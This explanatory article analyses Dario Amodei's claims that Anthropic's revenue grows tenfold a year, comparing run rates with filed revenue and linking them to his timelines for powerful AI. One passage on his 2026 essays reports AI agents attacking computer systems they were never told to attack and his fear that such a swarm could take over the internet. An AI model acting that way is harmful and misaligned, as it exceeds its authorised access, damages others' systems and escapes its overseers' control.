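# Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year, and what it implies for AI timelines

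## What has Amodei said about Anthropic's revenue and about when powerful AI will arrive?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Since 2025 he has repeatedly said that Anthropic's revenue grows about tenfold a year. He has also forecast that AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could exist within a year or two. He often makes both claims in the same interview. He hedged both, and his hedges about revenue proved too cautious, at least up to the spring of 2026.

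Amodei trained in physics and then biology before he moved into AI in 2014. At the Chinese search company Baidu, he and his colleagues found that speech recognition improved smoothly as they enlarged their models, according to a profile in Big Technology (2025). Researchers now call such patterns scaling laws: performance improves predictably with more computing power, more data and bigger models. He later led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, and left in December 2020 with the group that founded Anthropic. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," he told Jeremy Kahn for *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2025). The founders settled on selling to businesses. In mid-2025 most of the revenue came through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and *Who is Dario Amodei,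 the CEO of Anthropic?* (ABC News, 2026) put its valuation at well above $1.5 trillion.

### What the revenue figures measure

When Amodei gives a figure for a year, he usually calls it "revenue", but the numbers match Anthropic's run-rate revenue. A run rate is revenue from a recent period scaled up to twelve months, rather than the money a company earns over a year. A company that takes in $375 million in one month has a run rate of $4.5 billion, even if it earned almost nothing the month before.

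Run rate and annual revenue differ a lot for a company growing tenfold a year, though they differ little for one that grows slowly. If a run rate climbs smoothly from $1 billion in January to $10 billion in December, the company will have earned only about $3.9 billion over the year, because most of the dollar growth comes late in the year. "From $1 billion to $10 billion" therefore describes the run rate at the start and end of the year, not the year's revenue.

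The dated run rates below come from Big Technology and from VentureBeat (2026).

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | VentureBeat |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | VentureBeat |
| March 2025 | $1.4 billion | Big Technology |
| May 2025 | $3 billion | Big Technology |
| July 2025 | nearly $4.5 billion | Big Technology |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | VentureBeat |
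| February 2026 | $14 billion | VentureBeat |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | VentureBeat |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | VentureBeat |

Amodei's round numbers ($100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024, $9–10 billion for 2025) correspond to the run rates at the turn of each year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with US regulators on October 26 before selling shares to the public, lets readers check his numbers against booked revenue.

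Growth at this rate is also easy to overlook until late. Tenfold a year means doubling about every three and a half months. A company that reaches $100 billion in revenue at this rate was at $10 billion a year earlier and at $1 billion, or 1% of the way, two years earlier. Amodei gives an example with slower growth, in which something that doubles every six months looks, two years before it arrives, as if it were "only one-sixteenth of the way there".

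### The revenue claim, from 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, Amodei brought up revenue in his talks mainly as an old prediction that had come true. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute, he recalled that around 2019, when language models could barely produce a coherent paragraph, he and others had predicted that the models would bring in billions of dollars within five years. (The transcript is titled *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.) The tenfold figure he gave that evening was for spending rather than revenue. He said the amount that companies were willing to spend on making models was rising "something like 10X a year".

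Amodei gave the full revenue series on the *Big Technology Podcast* of July 30, 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said Anthropic's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024, and from $1 billion to "well above 4", perhaps $4.5 billion, so far in 2025. Steady tenfold annual growth would have brought it to about $3.8 billion by the end of July, so the company was slightly ahead of that pace.

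In that interview, Amodei seemed to half believe that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and to be embarrassed by the idea. He called himself "very conservative" and said that he always tells people business growth will slow down. He asked his listeners to suppose that the curve continued for two more years, which would put revenue "well into the hundred billions", but immediately added that he was not saying it would. Two more years of tenfold growth from $4.5 billion would bring revenue to $450 billion. Later, while defending Anthropic's ability to compete with much richer companies, he said that every year he suspects the company will grow at that scale again, and that every year he is "almost afraid to say it publicly" because it seems impossible.

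Amodei was firmer at the New York Times DealBook Summit on December 3, 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) quotes him as describing "uncertainty in how quickly the economic value is going to grow". The journalist Alex Heath, who attended, wrote up the interview in *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* for the newsletter Sources. Amodei repeated the series of revenue figures, now with $8–10 billion for the end of 2025, and said he did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion: "It's very uncertain." He called this range the "cone of uncertainty", a phrase the organisers also used to describe the recording on their page, DealBook Summit's *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble 'Concerns'*. The uncertainty mattered to him because Anthropic has to order data centres long before it knows what customers will pay.

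From a base of $8–10 billion, a range of $20–50 billion means revenue would grow about two- to sixfold, so even his high figure fell well short of another tenfold year. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem* quotes him more bluntly, saying that someone "really dumb" would extend the pattern from $10 billion to $100 billion, then adding "I don't believe that". The summary is machine-written, so the wording may not be exact, but the substance agrees with what Heath heard in the room.

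In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion to $9–10 billion over the whole of 2025. He called the growth "bizarre" and said one would expect it to slow, but the company had "added another few billion to revenue in January". He also said the curve could not go on forever because the economy is only so large, and "I would even guess that it bends somewhat this year". He still bet that growth would stay "pretty fast".

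In May, at Anthropic's developer conference, Code with Claude, Amodei said that the company had tried to plan for growth of tenfold a year "and yet we saw 80x". VentureBeat reported that the 80-fold figure was an annualised rate for the first quarter, covering both revenue and usage. An annualised rate is how much a company would grow if it kept up one quarter's pace for a whole year. Tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth, so "80x" means that Anthropic roughly tripled in three months. The run rates in the table are consistent with that, since three times $9 billion is $27 billion, which lies between the March and April figures.

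Tripling in a quarter, an annualised rate of about 80-fold, is extraordinary, but it is not clearly a break with the past. Between March and May 2025 the run rate rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion, which annualises to nearly a hundredfold. Over the roughly three months before that, it had grown at an annualised rate of about fourfold. Growth was very uneven within the tenfold year, and one quarter is a poor guide to the next three. Amodei did not present the 80-fold rate as something to expect. He called it "just crazy" and "too hard to handle", blamed it for Anthropic's shortage of computing power, and hoped for "more normal" growth.

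His remark about planning is harder to reconcile with the range of $20–50 billion he gave at DealBook in December. If Anthropic planned for tenfold growth that year, it planned for about $90 billion, nearly twice the top of that range. Perhaps the company wanted to be able to meet demand if revenue did grow tenfold, while he thought $20–50 billion was likely. The run rate had already entered that range by April.

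### The "country of geniuses" forecast

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI", which he described in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He avoids the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which most of his peers use for AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. He told the *Big Technology Podcast* that AGI and "superintelligence" are "totally meaningless" and sound like marketing.

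He spelled out the definition at the Council on Foreign Relations. Such models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners "across a whole bunch of fields". They could do anything a person can do on a computer, including any remote job, and could carry out tasks that take days, weeks or months. The "country" is a population of "genius remote workers". He added that they cannot do everything, because the physical world imposes restrictions. A model that wins mathematics prizes but cannot run a months-long project unaided would not meet this definition.

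He said on that occasion that the trends pointed to such models in two, three or "maybe four" years, so between early 2027 and early 2029. He put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent" and acknowledged that the technology might stop where it was, in which case people would laugh at him for ten years. Anthropic has officially given a narrower and earlier range of late 2026 or early 2027.

The main way Amodei could be wrong is if the models stop improving. In July 2025 he put the odds of that happening at some point in the next two years at "maybe 20 or 25%", whether for reasons nobody understood or because of a shortage of data or computing power. Models could keep improving for two years and still fall short of the definition of powerful AI, so his estimate doesn't imply a 75–80% chance of powerful AI by mid-2027. He thought the technology was fairly predictable, but found it "harder to say"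 when companies will spend a given sum on AI or when it will produce medical cures.

At DealBook, Amodei was asked whether AGI would need another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He answered, "I think scaling is going to get us there." In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

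Amodei gave his most careful odds in the interview with Patel the following month, where he distinguished a weaker claim from a stronger one. He was 90% confident in the weaker claim, that a country of geniuses will exist within ten years. He assigned about 5% to outside shocks, such as turmoil at several AI companies at once or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the factories where most advanced chips are made. He assigned another 5% to the possibility that AI won't master tasks whose results are hard to check. Developers can train a model on code because a computer can test whether the code works, but nobody has a quick test for a plan to reach Mars, a discovery on the order of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or a good novel. Amodei was "almost sure" that skill at the checkable tasks would carry over to the others, and thought it already did to a substantial degree.

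Amodei was much less certain that powerful AI would arrive within a few years, which is the claim that makes headlines. Later in the interview he gave roughly even odds that it would arrive within one to three years, by early 2029 at the latest. Fortune (2026) quoted him that month as saying only that "we could have" a country of geniuses in one to two years. Together, his statements of February 2026 amount to near-certainty by 2036, roughly even odds by 2029, and a serious possibility in 2027.

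In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which would be mid-2027 to mid-2028. So far, his forecast dates have not slipped as fast as time has passed. In the roughly fifteen months between his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations and the June essay, the early end of his window moved a few months later, and the late end moved earlier.

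Since the autumn he has said less about when powerful AI will come and more about the need to slow it down. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He wanted "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, he worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months, which is the closest his argument comes to a date. In February he had told Patel that the technology had gone "about as I expected", but in September he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), that he had not appreciated how fast it would progress and that the exponential was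 a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

In his latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei wrote that AI is now surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". He still considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants laws that limit how quickly AI may improve itself. This complicates his own forecast, because Anthropic is one of the few companies that set the pace. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei said that the wait could grow longer and that Anthropic had also delayed its next model.

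## Did Anthropic's revenue really grow tenfold a year?

Yes, Anthropic's revenue grew very nearly tenfold a year, whether measured by run rate or by recognised revenue, meaning what it booked under standard US accounting rules (GAAP). But the $9–10 billion Amodei gives for 2025 is the run rate at the end of December, which Fortune (2025) correctly described at the time as an "annualized revenue run rate of nearly $10 billion". Recognised revenue for that year was $4.585 billion.

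### Recognised revenue and run rate, year by year

| Year | Recognised revenue | Growth | Run rate at the turn of the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | $87 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4-fold | $1 billion | 11.5-fold |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 11.9-fold | about $9 billion | 9-fold |

The recognised revenue figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written digest of the filing, so they deserve some caution. Another source supports the 2024 figure. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) says that a Reuters reporter who reviewed a draft of the filing found that revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies about $383 million in 2024.

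In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its run rate had been growing "over 10x annually in each of those past three years", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. This slightly overstates the growth. The company had almost no revenue before 2023, so the first of the three years has no meaningful growth rate, and in each of the other two years growth was just under tenfold by one of the measures.

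Anthropic's recognised revenue matched or exceeded what its run rates implied. This is a useful check, because run rates were most of what outsiders had until the autumn of 2026. If the run rate had climbed smoothly from $87 million to $1 billion during 2024, Anthropic would have earned about $375 million that year. It recognised $386 million. A smooth climb from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 would have brought in about $3.6 billion. The company recognised nearly $1 billion more than that, since much of the year's growth came early.

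### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

Anthropic takes the usage fees of the last 28 days and multiplies them by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, as Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains from the company's filing:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees, last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the formula covers almost exactly a year. In May 2026 Willison quoted the same formula from a Reuters Breakingviews column, so Anthropic didn't devise a more flattering one for its share sale.

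Usage fees brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*. Most of the run rate therefore depends on four weeks of customer usage, and the formula multiplies any burst of activity by 13. An AI consultant told Axios in May that one client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. If the story is true and all that spending fell within one 28-day window, it added $6.5 billion to the run rate.

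Anthropic warns that the run rate doesn't replace GAAP revenue and isn't a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that holidays can move it. The run rate can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. The company estimates that these customers and others who broke its commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

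Anthropic also reports more revenue than OpenAI would for the same sales. Many customers buy Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20 (an invented fee). Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the $20 as an expense. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found this method, called gross booking, in the filing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that OpenAI would book only the net $80. The difference matters when ranking the two companies by size, but much less for the tenfold claim, because gross booking raises every year's figure by about the same proportion unless the platforms' share of sales changes.

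### Were the run rates real?

Some people thought Anthropic's revenue figures were invented. The best known is Ed Zitron (2026), who cited a court filing in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*. In March 2026 Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, declared under oath that the company had brought in revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date". That same month Amodei put the run rate at $19 billion. Zitron calculated the monthly revenue implied by each run rate announced since January 2025, and the months added up to about $6.66 billion. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* called that total a minimum. Zitron argued that either Rao had told a court that the business was much smaller than it was, or the company had been leaking "completely imaginary run rates" for years.

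The accounts show recognised revenue of $5.012 billion for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined, so Rao was probably counting only completed years and leaving out January and February 2026. Zitron's own sum was a decent estimate. Adding revenue from those two months to the recognised revenue for 2025 gives roughly $7 billion, so the run rates he distrusted had, if anything, slightly understated revenue.

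Zitron did better on profit. He predicted that the operating profit Anthropic expected for the second quarter would depend on a temporary discount on computing power from SpaceX. Anthropic made $974 million that quarter, then returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. But his prediction was about costs, and it doesn't cast doubt on the revenue figures.

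Willison had answered the sceptics in May. He wrote that Anthropic was publishing its run rates in the same announcements as its fundraising, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. He also argued that the real numbers would come out once the company filed to go public, and when they did, they confirmed that he was right.

His more lasting objection is that Anthropic tends to publish these numbers when it wants money. It announced the $14 billion run rate with a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and the $47 billion run rate with the $65 billion round in May. The $81 billion figure appeared on November 10 in an amendment to the share-sale documents, where the previous amendment had left a blank. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described an offering of about 801 million new shares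 at $70 to $78 each, worth $56–62 billion. As chief executive, Amodei has a strong reason to talk up growth while the company is raising money.

There is little sign that Amodei inflated the numbers. In late 2025 Anthropic told investors that its run rate could reach $70 billion by 2028, and it reached that figure in September 2026. Self-interest is easier to see in the choice of run rate as the measure, since the run rate at the end of 2025 was about twice the revenue recognised that year.

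### Growth in 2026

Anthropic's filings give recognised revenue through September, and the company has published a run rate for the end of October. Most of the recognised figures below come from Sacra and Ehsan. The $0.20 billion for the last quarter of 2024 is from Cape Fear Advisors, and the $0.79 billion for the second quarter of 2025 is from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 follow by subtraction. The July run rate comes from You and Bye, and Ehsan calculated the one for September 30.

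| Period | Recognised revenue | Same period a year earlier | Growth on previous quarter | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $2.04 billion | $0.20 billion | 48% | about $9 billion (end of December) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.731 billion | $0.38 billion | 132% | $30 billion (early April) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $11.555 billion | $0.79 billion | 144% | $47 billion (May) |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $16.956 billion | $1.38 billion | 47% | $65 billion (end of July), about $71 billion (September 30) |
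| October 2026 | not published | – | – | about $81 billion (October 31) |

In all four quarters, recognised revenue was more than ten times higher than a year earlier. Growth peaked at almost fifteenfold in the second quarter of 2026 and was above twelvefold in the third. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up fourteenfold from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

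Amodei's "80x" is also well above the growth in quarterly revenue. In the first quarter, the run rate roughly tripled, but recognised revenue grew 2.3-fold, which compounds to about 29-fold over a year. That is still enormous. Part of the gap arises because a quarter's revenue averages three months, while the run rate reflects only the last four weeks. Recognised revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, by 144%, which compounds to about 36-fold over a year.

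Then growth slowed abruptly. It was 46.7% in the third quarter, which compounds to about 4.6-fold a year (1.467⁴), down from an annualized 36-fold the quarter before.

Even so, Anthropic's run rate on October 31, 2026 almost exactly matched tenfold annual growth. In July 2025 Amodei gave a figure of about $4.5 billion. Growing tenfold a year for fifteen months would multiply that by 10^(15/12), or 17.8, to reach $80 billion. The actual run rate was $81 billion.

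This match doesn't show that growth was steady. At the end of July 2026, the same line stood at $45 billion and Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion, or 44% higher. The company lost almost all of that lead in three months. Its run rate grew quickly in the spring and slowed in the summer, rather than following the smooth curve between the start and end points.

### The third-quarter slowdown

Price cuts explain a small part of the slowdown. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Adding the $600 million back would lift the quarter's growth only from 47% to 52%.

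The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on the products. He thinks Anthropic went through a rough patch in which users disliked several of its Opus models and its Fable model had problems over data retention, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Product quality is a plausible explanation because Anthropic's customers move quickly to new models. According to Cape Fear Advisors, models released in the six months to September 30 brought in over 80% of the third quarter's revenue. Anthropic could therefore lose business within months if a rival released a better model.

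Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the October figure is the first evidence that he was right. The run rate rose about 9% over August and September together, then about 14% in October. One month is weak evidence, especially with this formula.

Anthropic's growth has slowed before. Its revenue grew 48% in the last quarter of 2025, then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was practically the same as in that earlier slow quarter, but the revenue added was not. In late 2025 Anthropic still added slightly more revenue than it had in the quarter before, while in the third quarter of 2026 it added $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors note that this was the first such drop in the quarters on record. Reuters reported that the slower growth disappointed some investors at a meeting in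 October.

### What a tenfold 2026 would require

Barring a collapse, Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2026 will be more than ten times that of 2025. Ten times the 2025 total is $45.9 billion, and Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It needs another $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, less than the $17 billion it booked in the third. At October's pace, it would have reached $45.9 billion around the end of November.

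It is less clear whether the run rate, the measure behind Amodei's series, will grow tenfold in 2026. Anthropic's latest published figure is still the one for October 31. Starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025, a tenfold increase means $90 billion by the end of December, which requires 11% growth in two months. A repeat of August and September would bring the run rate to about $88 billion, just short of that, while two more months like October would bring it to about $105 billion. If the starting point is $10 billion, the upper end of Amodei's range, the target is $100 billion and the run rate would need to grow by 23%. The December 31 figure could also come out low even if the trend holds, because the 28 days before it include Christmas.

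### How secure is the revenue?

Anthropic's run rate can also fall quickly, because most of its customers pay for what they use and can stop. According to Sacra, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, less than it earns in a single quarter. In the draft filing that Reuters saw, Anthropic warned that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts.

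Anthropic's dependence on a few of those customers was a serious weakness in 2025, when two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue. That dependence eased in the first nine months of 2026, when no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue and the five largest together supplied about a quarter. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September. But most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers spending more. Sacra estimates net revenue retention at roughly 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Few of them can increase their spending ninefold again without AI becoming one of their largest costs.

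Anthropic tells investors to expect run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply, but its record is too short to predict how sharply. Cape Fear Advisors estimated revenue for the year ahead from third-quarter revenue, which was about $68 billion when annualized. It estimated about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continued. Using the slowest of the eight growth rates it measured from the filing, it estimated about $193 billion, which is less than a threefold rise.

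## How does Amodei connect revenue growth to his timeline?

Amodei connects revenue growth to his timeline only loosely. He bases his date for powerful AI on how fast the models have been improving. He uses revenue growth mainly as evidence of how quickly a useful model spreads through the economy once it exists. The two arguments are easy to confuse, partly because he tends to make them in the same answer.

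### Why he expects powerful AI soon

The argument goes back to a document Amodei wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to Patel in February 2026, clever new methods matter much less than a few basic factors: computing power, the amount and variety of data, how long the model trains, and a goal it can keep getting better at as it grows.

Researchers first saw this working in pre-training, where a model learns to predict text. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow collection (mostly fan fiction, as Amodei remembers it) and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web text, and models of that kind began to do things nobody had taught them. Amodei recalls listing the sizes and prices of some houses and watching the model continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude statistical regression.

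Developers now add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Amodei says the gains follow the same pattern as before. Scores on mathematics contests rise "log-linearly" with training, meaning each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. Developers began with contest problems, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He expects reinforcement learning to repeat the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and he thinks that with enough variety the skills will carry over to tasks outside the training.

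He cites test scores as evidence. In the July 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from about 3% to 72–80% in eighteen months. In February he said scores on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months.

It is hard to tell from a model's test results what jobs it can do. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years a model could pass for a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel thinks this forecast came true, but he had assumed that such a model would also automate large parts of office work, and it hadn't.

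### Revenue as a second exponential

Amodei brought up the tenfold growth in February while arguing against two extreme views. One is that AI will take forever to spread through the economy, and the other is that once AI can improve itself, everything follows almost at once. He caricatured the second as building shells of solar collectors around the sun within nanoseconds. He offered Anthropic's revenue as evidence for a view between the two, in which the capability of the models grows on one fast exponential and their spread through the economy follows on another, "downstream" of the first.

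Amodei does not appear to base his date on revenue growth. In that conversation he guessed that revenue growth would slow during 2026, which would push back a date based on it, but he did not change his forecast for the technology. He also did not name a level of revenue that would mark the arrival of powerful AI. He gave a cruder test, which was that if a country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it".

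Revenue does affect the technology in one way, by paying for compute. If steady progress requires multiplying compute each time, someone has to fund each increase. Amodei pointed out that an AI company with no revenue couldn't raise money or sign compute deals for the following year. A collapse in sales could therefore delay powerful AI, but that is a much weaker claim than that the revenue trend predicts when it will arrive.

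### What the July 2025 illustration supports

Amodei came closest to mixing the two arguments in July 2025, when the interviewer asked why his timeline was so short. He cited both benchmarks and revenue, including his supposition that revenue would grow tenfold a year for two more years.

The example supports the modest point that a small economic impact today is poor evidence that a transformation is far away. In mid-2025, revenue was 1% of the $450 billion that the trend implied, so someone who looked only at AI's economic impact would have seen almost no sign of a transformation, even if it was two years away. Amodei compared this to the 1990s, when networks and computers were getting faster but few people saw that a global communications network would follow.

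The revenue growth so far doesn't show that the transformation is coming. A trend that is about to flatten looks the same at the 1% mark as one that will continue, and Amodei himself said that he assumed the endpoint. Even revenue in the hundreds of billions wouldn't establish that powerful AI exists, since Walmart and Amazon each take in more than $450 billion a year without it. That conclusion requires a separate argument that only something like powerful AI could earn Anthropic so much.

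### How far revenue could lag behind

Amodei estimated in February that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after a country of geniuses appeared in a data centre. He said he could "stretch it to five years", though he was sceptical of that.

He gave the example of medicine, where an AI might work out a cure but somebody must still manufacture the drug, take it through the regulators and get it to patients. He said Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the vaccine was developed. He thinks most of the economy will move faster than that. But he still expected that once revenue was in the hundreds of billions, it would grow at most three- to fivefold a year, or perhaps tenfold, even with a product as compelling as powerful AI.

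He then predicted more firmly that AI revenue will reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest case he found plausible, powerful AI arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. The five-year lag would run from 2028 to 2033, so he doesn't put much weight on it. Revenue in the slow case is also far below the trend, which would take Anthropic alone to $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

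### The data-centre arithmetic

This uncertainty matters most when Anthropic buys compute. Amodei explained the problem to Patel with round numbers. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion. Two more tenfold years would take it to $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. A data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve, so the company had to decide in early 2026 how much capacity it wanted for late 2027. If it trusted the trend, it would order $1 trillion of compute a year, which Amodei counted as a $5 trillion commitment because he assumed a five-year contract.

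He then asked what would happen if revenue fell short. He gave the $800 billion case himself, and the other rows follow from the errors he described.

| What happens | Revenue at end of 2027 | Yearly gap against $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth continues | $1 trillion | none |
| Revenue falls slightly short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Growth is fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
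| Tenfold growth comes a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said "there's no hedge on earth" that could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if it bought enough computing power for the forecast revenue and then earned $800 billion, 20% less than forecast. Its revenue would still have grown eightyfold in two years. Buying too little computing power would mean lost sales and slower research, but a company can survive those. Amodei therefore chose an amount that would cover strong growth, but not a full tenfold increase.

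The arithmetic somewhat overstates the risk of bankruptcy. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the interview soon afterwards, pointed out that a company with spare compute goes bankrupt only if it can't resell the capacity at a decent price. But the buyers would be other AI companies, which might well be short of customers at the same time.

Amodei also drew the odd conclusion that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion on compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and trains new models on the other half, for a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than the company predicted, profit rises because serving customers takes up compute meant for research. The company loses money if demand falls short, and the unused compute goes to research.

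Anthropic's 2026 results only partly fit Amodei's example. Its second-quarter profit came while demand exceeded its compute, as the example would suggest. But its third-quarter loss came after it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Amodei assumes in his example that a company that bought too little compute goes without, but Anthropic rented more at a high price.

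### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Patel described diffusion as "cope", something people say when a model can't do the job. Companies pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, he argued, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI worker ought to be much easier to take on, because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company can run as many copies of a good one as it likes. If companies still aren't buying AI labour on that scale, the most likely reason is that the AI can't do the work. His own video editors, for example, spend months learning his taste and his audience. He found that models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from a transcript but couldn't get better at it as an employee would.

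Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He said that developers can set it up very easily and that it works as well at a bank as at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt it many months earlier. At a large company, the lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then explain the plan to managers two levels down. But he granted part of Patel's point, saying he did not believe today's AI was basically AGI held back only by diffusion.

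The Claude Code example is good evidence that diffusion takes time, because both kinds of customer are buying the same product. But Anthropic's $10 billion in revenue was 0.02% of the wages Patel mentioned, and a delay of some months in corporate purchasing can't explain much of that gap. The models' missing abilities probably explain most of it. This is evidence against the view that the models of early 2026 could already do most jobs, which Amodei wasn't claiming.

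Mowshowitz sided firmly with Amodei here. He thought even the best users miss much of what the models can do for them. He predicted that people would automate most of the tasks white-collar workers do on a computer if they had ten years to adapt to the models that already existed. This is a guess, but it separates the two questions well, because it holds the models fixed and any further growth has to come from diffusion.

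### If powerful AI is near, why not buy more compute?

Patel's other objection was that Anthropic's purchases didn't match Amodei's beliefs. Someone who expects a country of geniuses within a few years, he argued, should want the biggest data centre available. The geniuses could start their own companies or work on making better AI if existing companies were slow to hire them. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run them. Anthropic's plans did look small by comparison. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared the $50 billion Anthropic had announced for American data centres with the $200 billion Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone.

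Amodei replied that so much compute doesn't exist yet, and that spending more on research brings diminishing returns once a company spends $50 billion a year. He also argued that a company that bet on powerful AI arriving in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if it came in mid-2028 instead. But he said the industry as a whole was building roughly what Patel wanted. He estimated that new capacity would be 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and triple each year to perhaps 300 in 2029, at $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year. That comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year by 2029.

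Mowshowitz sided with Patel this time. He accepted that a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by overextending, but he thought Amodei sounded more confident than his business decisions suggested he was. In his view, either Anthropic wasn't sure enough to stake everything, or nobody would have let it do so.

Amodei's bankruptcy argument seems sound, though, since he puts the odds of powerful AI within three years at roughly even. At those odds, a bet that ruins the company if the technology comes a year late is a bad one, even for someone nearly certain that it will come within ten years. The argument from diminishing returns is weaker. If extra compute meant extra geniuses, it is hard to see why the company would run out of profitable work for them.

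### The commitments Anthropic has made since

Anthropic is now a large buyer of compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), its November 10 filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest runs from 2031 to 2045. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

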